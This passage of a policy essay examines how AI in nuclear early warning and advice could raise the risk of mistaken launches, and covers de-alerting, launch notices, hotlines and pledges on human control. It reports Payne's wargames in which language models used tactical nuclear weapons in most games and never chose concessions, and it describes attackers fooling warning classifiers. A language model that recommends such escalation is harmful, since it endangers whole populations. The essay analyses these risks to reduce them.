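Horowitz gives another reason states might adopt launch on warning or predelegation, even if their missiles and submarines were safe from tracking and attack. If AI makes conventional war much faster, leaders may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. He thinks this can be overstated, because war plans already allow for a sudden conventional defeat.

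### AI in warning systems

A frightened state could use AI to make fast launch safer. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing systems use some automation to detect and track missiles, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information. Horowitz says that recognising a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Geist and Lohn hope that more reliable warning could ease the conflict between being ready to launch and avoiding accidents like the false alarm of 1983.

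Developers would have trouble building such a system, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. They would have to train it on simulations, and it might make unpredictable errors when faced with events the simulations left out. This training could also make the system especially likely to mistake realistic simulated data for a real attack. Such data caused NORAD's false alarm in November 1979.

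An opponent could also try to fool the system. Geist and Lohn describe how an attacker might find a pattern of launches that the AI would classify as harmless even though missiles were on their way. The attacker might not need access to the system to find one, and might be more willing to strike first if it became confident this would work. A third country could instead imitate an attack.

Even without interference, officers might trust the system too much. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable computer aid. Those with the aid did worse, missing events that it failed to point out and following its bad advice even when reliable evidence contradicted it. An officer whose AI system had been right for ten years would find it harder than Petrov did to reject an alarm.

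Too little trust in the AI is also dangerous, because officers might ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz expects users to judge AI better as they gain experience, but a state that feels vulnerable may adopt it out of fear at the worst time, while the technology is still overrated.

Shanahan worries more about AI outside the warning system. Intelligence agencies may use it to analyse satellite images or summarise reports, and a leader deciding whether to launch may not know that it has influenced the intelligence. A small error can matter a great deal. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, suppose an AI report wrongly raised the estimated chance of an attack that day from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the satellites then gave an alarm and the radars detected nothing, the apparent chance of a real attack would be 50% instead of 9%.

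It is unclear how far states have integrated AI into their nuclear systems. In September 2025 Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. A year later the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* stated that AI was being integrated into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards. The two may be describing different systems, or practice may have changed in the meantime.

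### AI as an adviser

AI might also recommend what to do. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI could play parts of military exercises better than people, and that commanders would then value its advice at least as highly as a human adviser's. Some workshop participants couldn't imagine leaders listening to a computer about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine getting used to it. Age seemed to explain part of the difference.

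In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. The two sides then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

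The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games and never chose any of the eight options for making concessions. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario about the fear of a first strike, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices. Payne reports that both sides used nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of games, which AI Frontiers describes as the models having "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time".

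GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A military that tested such a model only without deadlines might greatly overestimate how cautious it would be in a crisis.

Payne's games don't establish how an AI adviser would behave during a missile alarm. The deadline was the last turn of a game, not the last minutes before warheads arrived, and a losing player had little reason to hold back. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios' other details. There were few games and no human players for comparison. The models also played leaders who wanted to win, whereas an adviser might be told to look for reasons to doubt an alarm.

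AI Frontiers also objects to the premise, arguing that a leader would not hand the decision to a model or follow its advice against their own judgement. But a leader with eight minutes to decide and no firm view might be influenced by a confident recommendation without intending to defer to it.

### How much the risk might rise

The invented example in the section on false alarms gives a rough idea of what less time could do. If one alarm in 100 stays unresolved instead of one in 1,000, and the other figures stay the same, the yearly risk of a mistaken launch becomes

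2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002

which is ten times as high. Over 50 years it adds up to 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%, compared with about 1% before.

In the formula that Barrett and colleagues used, the share of unresolved alarms rises about tenfold for every eight minutes a leader loses, so a tenfold increase doesn't require a very large loss of time. AI could also lower that share. If better analysis cut the average time needed to resolve an alarm from 3.5 minutes to about 2.3, it would cancel out the loss of those eight minutes.

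The table varies the other inputs too. All the figures are invented, and the point is only to compare them.

| Situation | Alarms per year | Share unresolved | Chance of firing | Yearly risk | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Less time to decide | 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 9.5% |
| Less time, but AI removes nine in ten false alarms | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 1% |
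| Less time, and a leader who expects a disarming strike | 2 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 26% |
| Less time and fewer alarms, but officers check less and the leader trusts the system more | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 14% |

The true increase would be smaller if the rival protected its forces in other ways, if its leaders knew their warning system well enough to distrust it, or if the state already planned to launch on warning and had little time left to lose. Russia may be in that last position.

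The risk of launching on a false alarm would increase more for a state that had planned to ride out an attack, because its risk was almost zero to begin with. The increase would also be larger if alarms became more frequent, for example because of the growing number of space launches, or if both sides shortened their decision times. New weapons could leave leaders less time to decide even if neither side changed its posture. AI Frontiers warns that hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could leave them with less than ten minutes. Infrared satellites would still detect the rockets that launch the gliders, so the time lost would mostly be the time leaders have after radar confirms an attack.

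If early launch caused nearly all of the 0.002 annual risk, it would have to prevent about one deliberate attack every 500 years, rather than one every 5,000, to make the country safer. A state that overestimates its rival's AI would take on the risk without the benefit.

The total risk also depends on how long the posture lasts. At 0.2% a year, the risk over five years is about 1%, which a government might accept while it built safer forces. But temporary postures can outlast their purpose, as Harold Brown's interim measure has done.

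## Measures that give leaders more time

Governments can make a mistaken launch less likely by reducing the fear behind fast-launch postures, slowing the launch, or making false alarms rarer and easier to recognise. They can also try to ensure that humans decide whether to launch, which matters more if AI supplies the warning or the advice.

### Reducing the fear

A state that doubts its second strike can protect its forces without anyone's agreement, for example by keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers out of their garrisons. Apart from the cost, the main difficulty is that a rival may not regard such forces as defensive. Zhang sees China's build-up as an effort to guarantee retaliation, while some American officials see an attempt to reach parity.

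The country causing the fear could instead limit its own weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. From 1974, the treaty allowed each side a single site with 100 interceptors, far too few to stop a large retaliation. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build defences against smaller states such as North Korea.

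A limit on AI would be harder to agree on than a limit on interceptors. Inspectors can count interceptors, but they can't measure improvements in the software that searches satellite images for mobile launchers, and the leading country would want the same software for conventional wars. It might be more practical to limit the weapons that could strike the launchers, for example by keeping missiles with short flight times far away from them, although submarines could secretly carry such missiles closer.

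A leading country may refuse even limits that it could verify, because it would give up a military advantage while its rival gained security. Suppose its lead would halve the harm it suffered in a deliberate nuclear war, but would also raise its rival's yearly risk of a mistaken launch from 0.0002 to 0.002, as in the earlier example with less time to decide. A mistaken launch would do its full harm, since the rival's missiles would leave before anyone could destroy them. If q is the yearly chance of a deliberate war, the lead reduces the expected harm only if

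0.5q > 0.002 − 0.0002, or q > 0.0036

which is about one deliberate war every 280 years. If the lead could prevent all the harm from a deliberate war, the threshold would be half as high. A leader who thinks war likelier than that, or who ignores the rival's false alarms, would keep the lead. So might one who values it as leverage in disputes that never become wars.

Similar reasoning has stalled talks among the three largest nuclear powers. RFE/RL reported that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, said in February 2026 that "a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate" when several threaten the United States. China rejects three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

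In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes that these three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. A freeze would ease the fear of a larger attack, but it would not stop AI from helping existing weapons find their targets. China also has little reason to accept a freeze, because it would leave China with far fewer warheads than the United States.

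### What ended with New START

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its expiry on 5 February 2026 left strategic weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement. A week after the expiry, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*. By December, no negotiations had begun.

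The treaty had also given some protection to the systems that warn of an attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if something now blinds or interferes with a warning satellite, analysts could suspect that an attack is under way. A 1971 agreement partly covers this danger by requiring Washington and Moscow to tell each other at once if they detect interference with their warning systems. That agreement has no expiry date, and nor do their agreements on launch notices and emergency communications.

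Austin Long, a former Pentagon official whom the council quotes, said on-site inspections had helped American intelligence understand Russian forces. But the pandemic halted the inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty's expiry ended the legal basis for inspections several years after they had stopped.

### Giving up the early launch

In 2015 Vladimir Dvorkin proposed that the Russian and American presidents jointly give up launch on warning and stop rehearsing it. He argued that deterrence would not suffer, because both countries had highly survivable forces that guaranteed a second strike. He admitted that nobody could verify the promise at first, but pointed out that the two countries already trusted each other's unverified promise not to aim missiles at each other. Once relations improved, they could lower the readiness of their forces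 in stages and verify each stage under New START.

The promise about aiming is a weak precedent, because crews can restore a missile's targets very quickly and states give up almost nothing by keeping it. They would give up more under a ban on rehearsals. Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times, which suggests that a fast launch depends heavily on drill, and foreign intelligence might notice if large exercises changed. Neither government adopted the proposal. Russia has since written into its doctrine that it may use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data of an attack, and the treaty that Dvorkin wanted to use for verification is no longer in force.

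In War on the Rocks, Montoya and Kemp proposed that the United States give up launch on warning without waiting for Russia, and retaliate only after confirmed detonations. Podvig believes Soviet leaders planned to wait in the same way. Montoya and Kemp argued that launching earlier cannot reduce the number of warheads that explode on American soil. This is true if the attacker has already fired everything it intends to fire. An early launch might destroy missiles the attacker had held back, but the attacker would probably be ready to launch those early as well.

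A state that waits for detonations before launching accepts that the attack may first destroy missiles and kill leaders. The United States can accept that risk because it has submarines. The hypothetical state would give up its deterrent by waiting, because enemy defences would intercept all 12 of its surviving missiles, so neither Dvorkin's argument nor Montoya and Kemp's applies to it.

Some supporters of early launch worry that submarines may become easier to find. Montoya and Kemp answer that the United States could reinstate early launch if that happened. It could do so quickly if it kept its satellites, radars and ready missiles. But a rival would know this, and would have only Washington's word that the policy had changed.

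### Delaying the launch physically

Physical changes, which specialists call de-alerting, are more convincing. Crews could remove warheads or guidance parts from missiles, block silo lids, or open a safety switch that someone has to close by hand at each silo. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took US bombers and 450 older Minuteman missiles off alert, and within days Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would do the same with its bombers and about 500 ICBMs. Neither leader waited for a treaty, but the Minutemen were due for retirement anyway, so this is weak evidence that a government would de-alert missiles it meant to keep.

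Critics of taking missiles off alert fear that in a crisis both sides might race to make them ready again. Whichever finished first might be tempted to attack while the other could not reply, and each side's preparations could look like the start of an attack. The 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review gave a similar reason for keeping missiles on alert, warning that an adversary might attack before the United States had finished making them ready again.

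The danger of such a race depends on how much the side that is ahead could destroy. Suppose two states each have 300 missiles in silos with the warheads removed. Each can put warheads back on 100 missiles a day, and one starts a day early. If it fires its 100 ready warheads at 100 silos, each with an 80% chance of success, it destroys about 80 missiles and leaves 220, although the victim's crews would have to make those ready while under attack. But if the victim keeps all its warheads in five depots, ten attacking warheads, two per depot, would have about an 82% chance of destroying all five. De-alerting is therefore much safer if the warheads stay dispersed, and safer still if each side has submarines at sea that could retaliate whoever won the race.

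Supporters can also reply that a race would last hours or days, giving leaders time to talk, whereas a false alarm leaves them minutes. De-alerting would also reduce the risk in calm times, even if both sides abandoned it in every crisis. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the average yearly risk fell from 2% to 1% if leaders never believed an alarm outside a crisis. De-alerting only in calm times should have about the same effect, so the race would have to more than double the remaining risk to cancel the benefit.

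The weakest part of this reply is its estimate for calm times, which rests largely on the Norwegian rocket incident. If Podvig is right that officers and leaders tend to dismiss alarms in such periods, de-alerting is less useful then. The race to restore forces might also do more harm than the model predicts, since nobody has data on how states behave in such a race.

### What a rival could check

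The entries below are rough judgements.

| Measure | Could a rival check it? | Time to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing early launch from the war plan | Hardly, except by watching exercises | Minutes if crews stay trained |
| Waiting for detonations | No | None: a leader can simply change his mind |
| Piling earth on silo lids | Yes, by satellite | Hours |
| Storing warheads away from missiles | Only with inspections | Hours to days |
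| Making submarines slower to fire | Hardly, once they are at sea | Depends on the method |

The measures that leaders can adopt most easily are the hardest for a rival to verify. Even so, if the United States waits for nuclear detonations before retaliating, it lowers its own risk of a mistaken launch whether or not Moscow believes it is waiting. Verification matters more when a state asks its rival to delay launch decisions in return, or wants to ease the rival's fear of a first strike.

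Inspections also carry a risk for the state with the weaker second strike. A submarine's crew can't show an inspector that its missiles are disabled without giving away the submarine's position, and visits to mobile launchers could help a rival learn to recognise them. A government that fears that American AI will find its launchers has good reason to refuse inspections, even if it would like to keep its missiles at lower readiness.

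### Announcing launches and sharing warnings

Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have had to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an ICBM or SLBM. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and where the warheads should land. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices.

Advance notice of launches would have helped in March 1980, when a missile from a Soviet training launch seemed to be on a threatening course. It doesn't help when a failed chip or misread sunlight causes a false alarm, because there is no launch to announce. A notice can also fail to reach the people who need it. Norway announced its 1995 rocket launch, but the notice probably never reached the Russian radar operators. An attacker might also announce a test to disguise an attack, so officers should use a notice to explain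 only the missiles it describes.

Sharing live warning data could help when an alarm sounds but nothing has been launched. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would share information on missile launches. A temporary version had already worked in Colorado around New Year 2000, when Russian and American officers sat together in case the date change caused computers to produce false warnings. But disputes over taxes and legal liability held up the Moscow centre, then relations worsened, and it never opened.

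Sceptics object that a partner could send false data in a crisis. This is a serious problem, because a leader would then expect an attacker to deny attacking. In calm times the partner has little reason to lie, and its report that it has launched nothing adds to evidence that already points to a false alarm. Sharing data may also reveal what a state's sensors can't see, which would worry China and Russia more if they thought the United States was looking for a way to disarm them.

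China and Russia signed their own launch-notification agreement in 2009 and extended it for ten years in 2020. China has no such agreement with the United States and, in the Pentagon's words as Korda quotes them, "no appetite" for discussing one. It does sometimes give notice voluntarily. After China's submarine missile test in July 2026, a defence ministry spokesman said it had told "relevant countries" beforehand but did not name them, according to Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026). Voluntary notices help when they arrive, but American officers can't infer anything from the absence of one because China has never promised to send it.

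### Hotlines and the promise of talks

Leaders can use a hotline to ask about an alarm or explain one, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces and to set up a channel for incidents involving AI.

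Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the planned AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures. They are voluntary, and nobody can enforce or verify them. Even a good hotline would have limited use in the last eight minutes, when a leader would have to reach the rival, get an answer translated and decide whether to believe it. It may be more useful earlier, when one side can explain that its bombers are taking off because of a false alarm.

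Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but announced no arms control talks. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that the promised dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. In 1987, by contrast, Reagan and Gorbachev welcomed an agreement to open centres in both capitals to exchange information such as launch notices. The Arms Control Association says the five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Launch notification would be a sensible first subject for the new dialogue, because the United States and China are the only pair of the three countries without a launch notification agreement.

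### Keeping people in the decision

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement rules out a machine that launches by itself. But it covers only the decision, so AI could still detect the attack, estimate its size, summarise the intelligence and recommend a response. A president who had only eight minutes to decide and saw only an AI system's summary, not the original sensor data, would still satisfy the wording. The statement also doesn't say which human must decide, so leaders could still delegate launch authority in advance.

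Britain and France have also said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The paper does not list Russia among the states that have made this pledge, nor North Korea, whose law provides for an automatic strike.

Governments tried to agree on broader language at the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in April and May 2026. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that proposals to keep humans in control of nuclear command and communications had unusually broad support at first. One draft called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. According to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go*, the next draft replaced this with a general reference to discussing emerging technologies. InDepthNews reported that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in earlier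 drafts.

The conference then ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran. Human control had already been dropped from the text, though that issue did not cause the failure. The next review conference is not due until 2031.

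Trump and Xi have since gone somewhat further, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said after the Shenzhen meeting that they had agreed no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

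An agreement on warning systems would fill part of the gap. Horowitz suggests that the United States and China might agree on human involvement in early warning, since both want to avoid a war that neither intended. They could promise that trained officers would compare any AI assessment with data directly from the sensors. After the alarms of 1980, the Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to check NORAD's reports in the same way. Outsiders could hardly verify such a promise, and officers who had come to trust the AI might approve its reports without examining them closely. Each state would still have reason to keep the promise, because its own leaders would be the first to suffer from a bad warning. If Horowitz is right that insecure states take more risks with AI, the governments most tempted to remove the officers will be those that doubt their second strike.
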